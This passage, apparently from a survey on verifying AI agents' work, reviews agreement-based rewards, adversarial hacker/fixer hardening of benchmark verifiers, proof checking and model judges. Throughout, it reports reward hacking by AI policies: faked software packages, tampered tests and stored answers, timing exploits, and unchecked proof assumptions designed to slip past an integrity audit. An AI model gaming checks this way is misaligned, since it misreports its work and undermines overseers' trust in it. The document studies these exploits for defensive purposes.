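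This method raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code generation score by 14.5% in relative terms. Agreement can therefore partly replace ground truth, at least when the model already solves a fair number of problems.

Rewarding programs and tests for agreeing with each other can also favor the wrong answer. Suppose most of the programs and tests for the Fibonacci task start the series at 1, 1 instead of 0, 1. The wrong programs then earn the reward because they match the tests, and the correct ones do not. *CoSPlay* (2026), which improves programs and tests against each other without training, takes this risk into account. A test that no program passes may be a bad test, but deleting it is risky because it may also be the only one that exposes a bug they all share.

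Two features of ZeroCoder suggest that agreement will be least reliable on the hardest tasks. First, the method drops problems on which the results are too uniform, including those where almost every program fails almost every test. Second, Fan and colleagues found that a fixed selection rule becomes less accurate as training changes the coder and the tester, which makes the rewards noisier. They call this *selector drift* and correct for it by readjusting the rule during training with a small set of labelled problems, as few as ten, which raised the improvement from 14.5% to 21.6%. Ten labels are easy to obtain for ordinary programming exercises, but for problems that people cannot solve, they may be as hard to obtain as the reference solutions the method was meant to replace.

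## Attacking and repairing a verifier before stronger models meet it

A developer can have a model attack an existing verifier and fix the flaws it finds before training begins, instead of writing tests from scratch. This would reduce the cost of checking most if a cheap model could prepare verifiers for policies stronger than itself. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They kept the repairing model fixed, gave it more rounds of work, and measured how often stronger models could still cheat the repaired verifiers.

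Their audit of existing benchmarks suggests that many verifiers need repair. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 tried to pass 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work or seeing the verifiers. At least one attack worked on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A model judged which passes were hacks, and the researchers found no mistakes in the first 49 hackable tasks they checked by hand.

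The exact share of hackable tasks is uncertain. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, also reports 3,632 successful attacks but only 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968, including 13 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. That count is hard to reconcile with the later one. In the benchmark's next version, the Terminal-Bench team (2026) fixed issues in 28 of the 89 tasks.

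Many tasks could be exploited in more than one way. In a task about setting up a virtual display, the models faked the software packages, faked the running process, or replaced the program that reports the display's settings. Blocking one of these exploits leaves the others available, so a single repair is rarely enough.

### Isolation, attack and repair

If a verifier runs in the agent's workspace, the agent can tamper with the tests or the tools they depend on. Zeng and colleagues therefore begin by moving the verifier into a separate, sealed-off sandbox. Their program runs the reference solution in a throwaway copy of the workspace, records which files change, and makes a list of expected outputs. Only the listed files then pass from the agent's workspace to the sandbox. The first list is deliberately broad and usually covers the whole working directory, so an agent can still slip in files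 that the verifier should not trust.

The method then repeats the following steps for up to 15 rounds:

1. A *hacker* model reads the task, the verifier's source code and the output list. It gets three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. If an attempt earns the reward, a judge model decides whether it was an exploit or a real solution.
2. A *fixer* model studies the exploit and changes the verifier, the agent's workspace or the output list. It cannot change the task instruction.
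3. The repair goes through three gates that protect legitimate solutions.
4. If the repair passes, the hacker attacks the new version in the next round. If it fails, the fixer gets the reasons and can revise it a limited number of times.

The first gate is patch review, in which a model compares the verifier before and after the repair and blocks changes that weaken real checks, hide the tests or alter what counts as completing the task. The replay gate then runs a collection of known legitimate solutions, including the reference, and every one must pass. Finally, in the fresh solve, a model that has seen neither the reference nor the verifier attempts the task from the original instruction. If it succeeds, its solution is added to the collection for later replays.

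The fresh solve can catch false rejects that replay misses. In one task, the agent had to write a program that classifies images. A repair passed all 11 replays, but the fresh solver wrote a valid program that needed a file missing from the new output list. The gate rejected the repair, and the fixer restored the file while keeping its new checks.

The hacker can read the verifier, which a policy in training normally can't do. This access is meant to make up for the hacker being the weaker model. The loop stops early if all three attacks fail, provided that it has already accepted a repair and no earlier attack has earned the reward on the current version. A verifier that reaches this point has withstood one hacker with a small budget, and stronger attackers may still get through.

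### Results against stronger attackers

In the main experiment, GPT-5.6-Luna repaired the verifiers of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Three stronger models then attacked them, with three attempts per task in each condition. *Blind* attackers saw only the task and its workspace, while *informed* attackers could also read the current verifier. Each model also attempted the tasks honestly, to test whether the repairs caused the verifiers to reject correct solutions. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the original verifier, after isolation, and after the full 15-round process.

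| Model | Blind attacks | Informed attacks | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 30.1% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 96.1% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 94.4% → 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 19.9% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 89.9% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 91.2% → 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 19.9% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 78.4% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 81.4% → 79.1% |

Isolation accounts for about two thirds of the drop in Opus 5's blind attacks, but it barely affected informed attacks. The repairs reduced both kinds of attack and did little harm to honest work.

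The repairs reduced the stronger attacker's relative advantage only when the attackers could not see the verifier's code. In these blind attacks, Opus 5 initially succeeded three times as often as Gemini, and about one and a half times as often after the repairs. When the attackers could see the code, Gemini's success rate fell by about half and Opus 5's by only about a third, so Opus 5's relative advantage grew.

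The per-task figures are less encouraging. After the repairs, at least one of Opus 5's three informed attacks still worked on 71.6% of the tasks, compared with 17.6% for blind attacks. A policy in training usually cannot read its verifier, but it makes far more than three attempts and learns from the reward on each. Its chance of finding a successful attack on a given task could therefore be well above 17.6%.

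The researchers repeated the experiment on two other collections. In KernelBench, an agent writes programs for graphics processors, and the verifier has to measure correctness and speed. GPT-5.6-Terra repaired 53 of these tasks. The success rate of Opus 5's blind attacks fell from 93.1% to 3.1% after isolation and to zero after the repairs. But its informed attacks still succeeded 81.1% of the time, down from 98.1%.

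One KernelBench task shows how an attacker can keep finding holes in a verifier as it is repaired. The hacker first tampered with the stored answers. After the fixer protected them, the hacker submitted programs that computed correctly during the correctness check and did almost nothing during the timed runs. The fixer began checking the timed runs too, so the hacker reused an earlier result, and the fixer then changed the input each time. After five accepted repairs, the hacker failed three times in a row and the loop stopped. Opus 5 later found another exploit, which moved the work to a part of the machine that the timer did not measure.

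SETA's command-line tasks are generated automatically, so of the three it is the closest to what a developer would mass-produce for training. It also gave the weakest results. On 155 tasks that Luna repaired, the success rate of Opus 5's blind attacks fell from 90.1% to 62.8% and then 35.1%, and that of its informed attacks fell from 98.9% to 74.2%. False rejects also rose, with honest success falling from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini.

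Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* to cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks without fatal design flaws.

### Which parts of the method matter

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and had Opus 5 attack the resulting verifiers on the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They also tried showing the fixer up to 15 successful attacks on the isolated verifier and having it patch the verifier once.

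| Version | Blind attacks | Informed attacks | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Hacker cannot read the verifier | 25.8% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Fixer cannot change the output list | 24.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| No isolation | 33.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| No patch review | 13.7% | 66.3% | 93.5% |
| No replay | 9.5% | 65.7% | 87.6% |
| No fresh solve | 9.8% | 73.2% | 91.5% |
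| None of the three gates | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |
| One-off repair, with gates | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One-off repair, without gates | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |

When the weak hacker could not read the verifier, the verifier remained almost as vulnerable to informed attacks as it was with isolation alone. The one-off repair made it less vulnerable, but not as much as the full method did, probably in part because the one-off repair used less compute.

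Removing all the gates blocked more attacks but lowered honest success by 20 percentage points, so the attack figures mean little without the figures for honest success. When the three gates were removed one at a time, only removing replay clearly changed honest success. The evidence that the fresh solve works as a protection comes more from individual examples, such as the image classifier.

Earlier work by Zhong and colleagues shows that when this protection is too weak, a repaired verifier can reject honest solutions. On KernelBench, they tested each repair only against the reference solution, which didn't submit its program in the standard way. Gemini 3 Flash's repairs reduced attacks by much stronger models to zero, but the final verifier also rejected every honest attempt, so the researchers had to have the model relax it. On Terminal-Bench, where a model did attempt each repaired task,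 blind attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39% to 17%, but honest success still dropped from 76.1% to 65.2%.

### What the repairs cost

Zeng and colleagues recorded what they spent on model calls, which is part of F in the formula for relative checking cost. The table shows this spending spread over 1,000 and 10,000 attempts at each task.

| Collection | Average per task | Per attempt, over 1,000 | Per attempt, over 10,000 |
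|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | $1.45 | $0.00145 | $0.000145 |
| SETA | $1.65 | $0.00165 | $0.000165 |
| KernelBench | $4.42 | $0.00442 | $0.000442 |

If each attempt costs $0.50 to produce, as in the invented example at the start, repairing a Terminal-Bench verifier adds 0.29% to the cost over 1,000 attempts and 0.029% over 10,000. The recorded totals exclude preparation and some of the judging, patch review and summarizing. They also exclude the cost of writing the original verifiers and reference solutions. But even if the true cost of repair were ten times the recorded total, it would add only 2.9% over 1,000 attempts.

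Sharing repairs between tasks can lower F further. Zhong and colleagues kept a common store of repairs for the 100 KernelBench tasks, which all use the same evaluation code. The final verifier for one task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Sharing can also undo improvements. The fixer once corrected a shared defence that was blocking legitimate programs, but later updates from the store overwrote the correction.

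These figures do not establish a flat cost, because the repaired verifiers still let many attacks through. Later rounds of repair also help less. Opus 5's informed attacks succeeded 96.1% of the time after isolation, then 76.8% after two rounds of repair, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. The success rate fell by almost 10 points per round at first and by less than 1 point per round at the end. The success rate of blind attacks had fallen to 13.1% by round five, and the next ten rounds lowered it by only one more point. At the final pace, reducing the success rate of informed attacks to 10% would take almost 70 more rounds.

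Each round is cheap, so money is probably not the main obstacle. The fixer can repair only what the hacker finds, and the loop stops working on a task when the hacker finds no new exploits. A developer could use a stronger hacker. Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker from the same generation as the policy would be unlikely to miss exploits that the policy can find, because the two can use similar tricks. Such a hacker would cost more per round, but the cost would still be spread over every attempt at the task. This seems to be a better way to keep the cost flat than repairing each verifier once with a weak model, though it means no longer relying on weak models alone.

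Some holes cannot be closed by changing the verifier. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. From inside the sandbox, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the environment has to be rebuilt to make the difference visible.

### Tasks that the weak model cannot solve

The experiments tested a gap in attacking skill more than a gap in ability to do the tasks. Luna could both hack and solve all 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, at least with the reference solution as a hint. The method needs a reference solution to build the first output list, known solutions to replay, and a solver that can do the task unaided. If only the newest policy can solve a task, a weaker solver would fail at the last gate and the loop would reject every repair, even the good ones.

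The measurements also relied on a strong model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to decide which of the rewarded attempts counted as attacks, so its mistakes affect all the attack figures. Zeng and colleagues did not train a policy on the repaired verifiers. Their attackers were already trained models instructed to cheat, whereas a policy in training can discover exploits gradually.

### Training on repaired verifiers

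In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained policies on repaired verifiers, comparing repairs made once before training with repairs made throughout the run. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and the larger Qwen3-32B made the repairs. The 256 training tasks fell into eight families, each with a different kind of hole. In some versions of the experiment, a successful repair spread automatically to similar tasks.

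The program checked each passing attempt for signs of an exploit, such as changes to protected tests. When it found any, it left the reward unchanged, so the policy gained nothing by disguising the exploit, and repaired the verifier for later attempts. The researchers then tested the trained policies on 120 new tasks whose verifiers they had not repaired, using a hidden check to count only real solutions.

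| Repairs | Hacks during training | New tasks solved within eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.90% | 21.7% |
| Before training, task by task | 37.19% | 20.8% |
| Before training, spread to similar tasks | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| During training, task by task | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| During training, spread to similar tasks | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Repairing task by task before training did not help because it fixed only 9 of the 256 tasks. Applying those few repairs to other tasks raised the total to 192, and hacking almost disappeared even though 64 tasks were still exploitable. Lu and colleagues think these were too few for the policy to learn to hack within the 160 training steps. If so, a developer may not need to fix every task, at least for a short training run.

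Repairs during training reached all 256 tasks, but their 5-point advantage over the best version of advance repair could be due to chance, since each was run only once. Waiting too long was clearly harmful, because repairs that began only after a policy had learned to hack stopped it from hacking the repaired tasks but not the unrepaired ones.

The verifier repairs in the last row took 0.49 hours of GPU time and a full training run took 108 to 196 hours, so the repairs added less than half a percent to the run's compute.

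Another version used no reference solutions. It waited until the policy had produced a passing attempt with no sign of hacking, then used that attempt to check that repairs did not block honest work. It did about as well, with a 0.07% hack rate and 45.8% of new tasks solved, but it still depends on the policy solving the task honestly at some point.

On another 32 tasks, the verifiers were already isolated but had only two or three tests each, and 22.3% of attempts were hacks. Isolation had fixed none of these tasks because the policy was exploiting cases the tests didn't cover. The repair program looked for inputs on which passing programs gave different outputs and turned them into new tests, which cut hacking to 2.1%.

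These results do not show that a weak model can protect a verifier from a stronger policy, since the repair model was eight times the size of the policy. The researchers had also trained the policy on 3,000 examples of hacking beforehand, so it may have hacked more readily than an ordinary model. The advance repairs addressed only exploits that the untrained policy could find. Using a dedicated hacker that reads the verifier, as Zeng and colleagues did, might have led to fixes for far more than nine tasks.

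Reports from larger training runs suggest that repairs have to continue during training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used an agent to attack its training environments and repaired them until the agent found no exploits. It kept checking during training, and confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts. There was no comparison run, and the figure leaves out any hacks that the checks missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also audited its environments in advance, but still made 305 fixes across 114 of them during the run, some for broken tasks rather than exploits.

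It is less clear that stronger policies need more repairs. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for confirmed hacks among the tasks that models passed on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. The share rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Models' access to files and the internet varied between tests, so the figures are not a clean comparison, but they are a reason not to assume that hacking rises steadily with capability. The newest models may be able to exploit the same holes but do so less often. If so, a developer who stopped making repairs would be relying on the policy not to exploit them instead of on the verifier.

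## Formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, while a test suite covers only some. To verify a program by proof, someone first writes a *formal specification*, a statement in a logical language of what the program must do. The policy then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a *proof checker* accepts or rejects the proof.

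### What a proof checker does

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a small set of fixed rules. The checker only compares each step with the rules, so the result doesn't depend on the idea behind the proof or how the policy found it. If the rules only derive true statements from true statements, no false statement has a proof. A stronger policy can then prove more true statements, but it still can't prove a false one. For a fixed statement, the false-accept rate therefore doesn't depend on how strong the policy is.

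The checker itself could still have a bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, addresses this risk in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) with a *kernel* of a few thousand lines that does all the checking. The kernel is short enough for people to audit completely, and independent versions in other programming languages cross-check it. Nobody then has to trust the AI that writes the proofs. Program verifiers such as Dafny instead translate the program and its specification into many small *proof obligations* and pass these to an automatic solver, so users have to trust the solver and the translation as well.

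False rejects depend on the policy, because a correct program fails if the policy cannot write its proof. A stronger policy should therefore cause fewer false rejects and no more false accepts. In the formula for relative checking cost, v is small because running the checker takes little compute, and N can be very large because the specification needs repair only if it was wrong to begin with. This makes proof checking the strongest case for a flat cost. However, writing the proof is extra work, and it counts toward the cost of checking even when the policy does it.

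### A specification for sorting

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the specification has one condition:

**Ordered:** for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].

A program that returns an empty list for every input meets this specification. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the condition holds vacuously, and the proof takes one line. The checker is right to accept the proof, so the false accept is due to the specification.

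Some obvious repairs also fail. If the output must have the same length as the input, a program can return a list of zeros. If it must contain the same numbers but the specification ignores repeats, a program can turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. A sound specification adds this condition:

**Permutation:** every number occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input.

Only one output meets both conditions for any given input, so every program that passes sorts correctly, though it may be too slow to be useful. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds an ordered one would pass, because neither condition limits running time.

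For harder tasks, De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, this could be a program that repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining number. The policy writes a fast version and proves that the two programs give the same output on every input. Tests against a brute-force reference solution use the same idea, but they compare the programs only on the inputs someone chose to run.

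### The cost of proofs

For most software, a proof of correctness used to cost more than the bugs it would prevent. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. By 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof and about half a day's work for every line of code. Kleppmann's wild guess is that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

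Automatic solvers reduce the work but do not remove it, because they need hints called *proof annotations*. One kind is a *loop invariant*, a fact that stays true each time the program goes around a loop. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) show a 16-line C function that adds an item to the end of a list and needs 34 lines of annotations. They also note that verifying Amazon Web Services' authorization engine took experts four person-years.

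Kleppmann expects AI to remove most of this cost. Models are getting good at writing proofs, and it hardly matters if they make things up, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the models can try again.

As early evidence, De Moura reports that one mathematician working with an AI agent formalized the Prime Number Theorem in three weeks, in 25,000 lines of Lean. An earlier formalization had taken dozens of contributors more than a year. Measured crudely in lines per person, the mathematician's rate was about 40 times that of the seL4 project, but the two kinds of proof are hard to compare and the figure leaves out the cost of running the AI.

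In another experiment, Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. It proved that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gibibyte returns the original data. That theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged, so zlib's existing tests, which Claude's version had passed, were still needed to cover what the theorem left out.

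Ammann (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a research programme at the UK government funding agency ARIA. AI would do the hard work of searching for proofs "while the checker stays small and trusted". The programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building verification tools because frontier AI had improved faster than expected.

Ammann also wants to verify physical systems such as power grids, where a *certificate* could replace an ordinary proof. One example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles, which shows that the system is stable. Such a function can be very hard to find but much easier to check. However, the proof is about a mathematical model of the grid, so if the model is wrong, the real grid may fail despite a valid proof. Ammann accepts that trust then depends on the specifications and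 assumptions, which people have to audit, and the programme also funds tools to help them.

### Training against a program verifier

De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" holds when the statement being proved is fixed, but a policy in training may be able to change the statement. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, had to guard against this when they used program verifiers to train Qwen models.

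Every task came with a specification. In *code generation*, the policy wrote both the program and its proof annotations. In *annotation repair*, it received a correct program and wrote only the annotations. The policy had up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read its error messages and revise. The tasks came from DafnyBench, which contains mostly small programs, and SWE-Proof, whose programs model fixes to real Python projects.

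Because a group of attempts that all fail teaches the policy nothing, Ma and colleagues did not simply reward a pass. They gave partial credit for the share of proof obligations that the policy met, and adjusted it as follows:

**score = Ω + 2 (if everything verifies honestly) − 1 (if the specification changed) − 3 (if the proof cheats)**

Ω is the share of obligations proved, calculated for each kind of obligation and then combined in a weighted average. The most important kind in code generation is the *postcondition*, a statement that must be true when the program finishes. Ma and colleagues fixed the list of obligations in advance, so the policy could not raise Ω by setting itself easier ones.

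Suppose a task has four postconditions, with a weight of 1 as a group, and two safety obligations, such as staying within the bounds of a list, with a weight of 0.5 as a group. The policy proves three of the postconditions and both safety obligations, so Ω is (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.83. The policy has three ways to deal with the unproved postcondition.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
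| Proves the last postcondition | 3 |
| Leaves it unproved | 0.83 |
| Deletes it from the specification | 0 |
| Tells the verifier to assume it is true | −2 |

The verifier alone would accept the submissions in the first, third and fourth rows. The *integrity audit*, a separate check that can overrule the verifier, keeps a policy from benefiting from the last two. It compares the submitted specification with the original, clause by clause, and looks for commands that make the verifier accept something without proof.

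Before training, 10% to 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit for these shortcuts, depending on model size. In one recorded attempt, the policy's reasoning identified that the specification was impossible to satisfy. The policy then used an unchecked assumption to complete the proof, and the verifier reported that everything had been proved. After the penalty, the policy's output included explicit reasoning about whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit.

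After training, the largest policy, with 35 billion parameters, solved 93.5% of new DafnyBench code generation tasks, up from 66.1%. When trained with a simple pass-or-fail reward, it solved only 71.0%. On SWE-Proof, the share of tasks solved rose from 56.3% to 100%. Audit failures fell to nearly zero on DafnyBench and to 0.4% of submissions on SWE-Proof code generation.

The audit's comparison with the original specification is hard to exploit, but its search for forbidden commands is less secure. The search relies on a list and, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, is only as strong as that list. A stronger policy might find a command that the list omits. The false-accept rate of the whole system can therefore depend on how strong the policy is, even if that of the underlying logic does not.

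The annotation repair results directly measure false rejects, since the programs in that task were already correct. The table shows the share of correct DafnyBench programs that each model failed to get verified. The Qwen models, unlike the Claude models, had been trained on the task.

| Model | False rejects |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.3% |
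| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.6% |

This matches the prediction of a flat cost. Running the verifier also took little time compared with the rest of the training. A step for the 35-billion-parameter model took about an hour on 32 graphics processors. Updating the policy took just over half of that and generating the attempts about a third, so computing all the rewards, including verification, took less than a fifth.

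The value of a proof can depend heavily on what its specification describes. In a further experiment, the policy wrote a patch for each software issue in SWE-Proof, along with a program modelling the correct behavior, to be formally verified. At the last evaluation of the better of two training runs, the program verified for 87.2% of the 109 issues, but the patch passed the project's hidden tests for only 72.5%. In at least 16 cases, the policy had a valid proof about the model but a patch that failed the hidden tests.

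### Who checks the specification?

The benchmarks supplied all the specifications in these experiments. In other work someone has to write them, and sources disagree about how hard that is. Kleppmann thinks it is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says it often takes more effort than verifying the program. The paper's experts needed several person-weeks to specify 164 short functions, probably an hour or two each.

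People also have to read the specifications, so machine-checked proofs may not save them much time. In SWE-Proof's annotation repair tasks, the policy's input averaged 158 lines, of which 122 were specification. A reviewer who trusted the proof and read only the specification would still read about three quarters of the text. Proofs save the most reading on tasks like sorting, where the specification stays short however elaborate the program becomes.

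Models could also write the specifications. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* using 1,403 C programs, 500 correct and 903 faulty, that people had written for 500 programming contest problems. A model received the problem in plain language and one of the programs, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification. An automatic verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

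A good specification should let a correct program pass and make a faulty one fail. But a faulty program can also fail because the specification is wrong or does not compile. To separate these cases, Wang and colleagues ran each faulty program on up to 40 tests and recorded which results its specification allowed.

| Model writing the specifications | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Faulty programs with a usable specification that matched the problem |
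|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 26.0% |

Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a usable specification that matched the problem. Few faulty programs passed, mainly because most programs failed, whether correct or faulty.

Faulty programs that passed usually did so because the model had fitted the specification to the faulty code, and less often because the specification was merely too weak. Fitted specifications accounted for 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 false accepts. In these cases the verifier confirms that the code meets a specification of the wrong behavior, much as a faulty program can pass faulty tests when a policy is rewarded for making the two match.

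A specification copied from the code can be easier to prove than one based on the problem. In one problem, which asked for the number of cells in a growing diamond shape, the program correctly returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a specification that required the result to equal 2n(n − 1) + 1. The verifier proved this immediately, but a copied specification would have passed just as easily if the formula in the code had been wrong. When GPT-5.5 was also given the problem, it defined the shape step by step, as the problem did. That specification was closer to the requirement, but the solver could not complete the proof. Across the correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications verified 36.6% of the time when it was given only the code and 25.2% when it was also given the problem.

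Letting the models revise their specifications after seeing the verifier's output raised the average share of faulty programs with a matching specification from 25.0% with a single attempt to 29.5%. But GPT-5.5 did best after its first revision and then got worse, perhaps because further revisions moved some specifications towards the faulty code.

The quarter is a rough estimate. The automatic classification could count a specification as matching even if it allowed half of the wrong results, but it could not classify many of GPT-5.5's more complex specifications. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 to be correct, while the automatic method found only seven.

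HoarePrompt, an informal method, did much better at telling correct programs from faulty ones. It has a model describe in plain language what is true at each point in the program and then judge whether the program solves the problem. On 200 of the 500 problems, GPT-5.5 with HoarePrompt accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones. A developer who switched from this judge to model-written specifications would reject far more correct programs and accept only slightly fewer faulty ones.

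### Do stronger models write better specifications?

Yang and colleagues found large differences between generations of models. They gave six models a description and a correct program for each of the 164 functions and asked them to write a specification. A specification passed if a prover could show that it allowed every known correct result, about 756 per function, and could not show that it allowed any of ten wrong ones. The pass rate rose from 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.6% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and from 4.3% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rate, 28.0%.

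Much of this improvement was in syntax. Only 14.6% of GPT-4o's specifications compiled, compared with 78.0% of Gemini's. The scores also depend heavily on the prover, since a failed proof may mean that the specification is wrong or just that the prover is too weak. The same prover could confirm all the correct results for only 30.5% of the specifications that human experts had written, so the test could show little about whether Gemini's were worse.

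The two studies are compatible. Yang and colleagues always supplied a correct program, so copying the code did no harm. Wang and colleagues also supplied faulty programs. In their study, GPT-5.5 was hardly better than GPT-5.4-mini at producing a matching specification, although many more of its specifications compiled and it let through fewer than half as many faulty programs. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have held back the stronger model.

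*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) reports a similar pattern in older models that wrote checks for points inside a program. Increasing model size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the score for whether the checks held on correct runs from 0.28 to 0.63, but raised the score for catching planted faults only from 0.17 to 0.26.

Stronger models are clearly better at the formal language, but the evidence that they are better at capturing what someone meant is weaker. None of these studies included a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may do better. To keep the cost of checking flat, they would have to do better on the tasks that only they can solve, where people would find their specifications hardest to check.

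### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In mathematics, a theorem's statement serves as the specification. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing an internal model's reported solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expected people to find more errors.

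It is unclear whether the three withdrawn manuscripts came with machine-checkable proof code. If they did not, machine checking would probably have prevented the withdrawals, because a proof checker would reject a step with the wrong sign. If they did, the code must have proved something other than what the manuscripts claimed, for example by assuming the faulty step.

People without proof code had to follow the whole argument and any other manuscripts it relied on. Proof code let them skip the argument, but they still had to compare the formal statement, its definitions and its assumptions with the original problem. This comparison is easiest for a famous problem, because its statement is often short and many mathematicians know what it should be. The 14 revisions included corrected statements and clarified hypotheses, which shows that statements can be wrong too, and a proof checker cannot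 verify that a statement is the one its author intended.

A proof checker also cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote a short script that produced and verified an impressive-looking identity that involves the golden ratio, the Gamma function and the Riemann zeta function but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2. A policy rewarded for every new theorem could produce endless variations of this identity without a single false accept. They also prove that, in their mathematical model of the problem, access to a perfect checker does not help a system learn which true statements are valuable. The system has to learn that from examples of mathematics that people already value.

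## Model judges and monitors

A developer may want a web page that is pleasant to use or a theorem worth proving, but these qualities are hard to capture in a test or a formal specification. Another model can assess such work. A *judge* scores the finished outcome, and a *monitor* reads the policy's actions or reasoning along the way. Both usually run again for every outcome, so they mainly add to v in the formula for relative checking cost, while tests and specifications mainly add to F.

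### How a judge scores an outcome

The simplest kind of judge reads the work and scores it against a *rubric*, a list of points to look for. *The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper from the Qwen Team, describes a rubric judge for web pages. The judge checks the page's code and screenshots against about 26 items per task. More than a third of the items are about whether the page works, and the rest cover content, appearance, layout and similar qualities.

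This judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.91, depending on which model did the judging. But in 15,698 head-to-head comparisons, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, although ties may explain some of the disagreement. Errors on individual pages can average out when a developer compares models over hundreds of tasks. They matter more in training, because the update rule compares individual attempts at the same task.

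A screenshot shows a page in only one state, and many faults appear only when someone uses the page, so the Qwen Team built a second judge that tries the page out. One model plans all the clicks, scrolls and keystrokes in advance, a program carries them out in a real browser, and a judge model scores the recording and the code against the rubric. Choosing each action after seeing the result of the last would be closer to how a person tests a page, but the team considered this too expensive and too prone to accumulating errors.

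Policies trained on rewards from judges that did not try out the page learned to inflate their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the policy did better on test tasks.

The Qwen Team's judge for whole software projects turns the project's specification into a checklist, explores the code, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. Early versions often read the code without running it, fixed the policy's bugs before scoring, or dismissed a failing test as unimportant. The team measured how often the judge, given up to four projects, picked the one that did best on the original tests. Better instructions raised this from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even more detailed ones lowered it to 59.6%.

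Accuracy also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best project 70.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the projects that Opus 4.7 passed averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the original tests.

The team also used a judge to choose training data. A policy trained on 9,139 projects that the judge had passed scored 23.5 on a later test, compared with 21.6 for a policy trained on the same number of random projects and 24.8 for one trained on all 19,050. The team had to produce all 19,050 projects before the judge could choose among them, so using the judge saved training time but did not reduce the work of producing projects.

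### Scalable, faithful and robust

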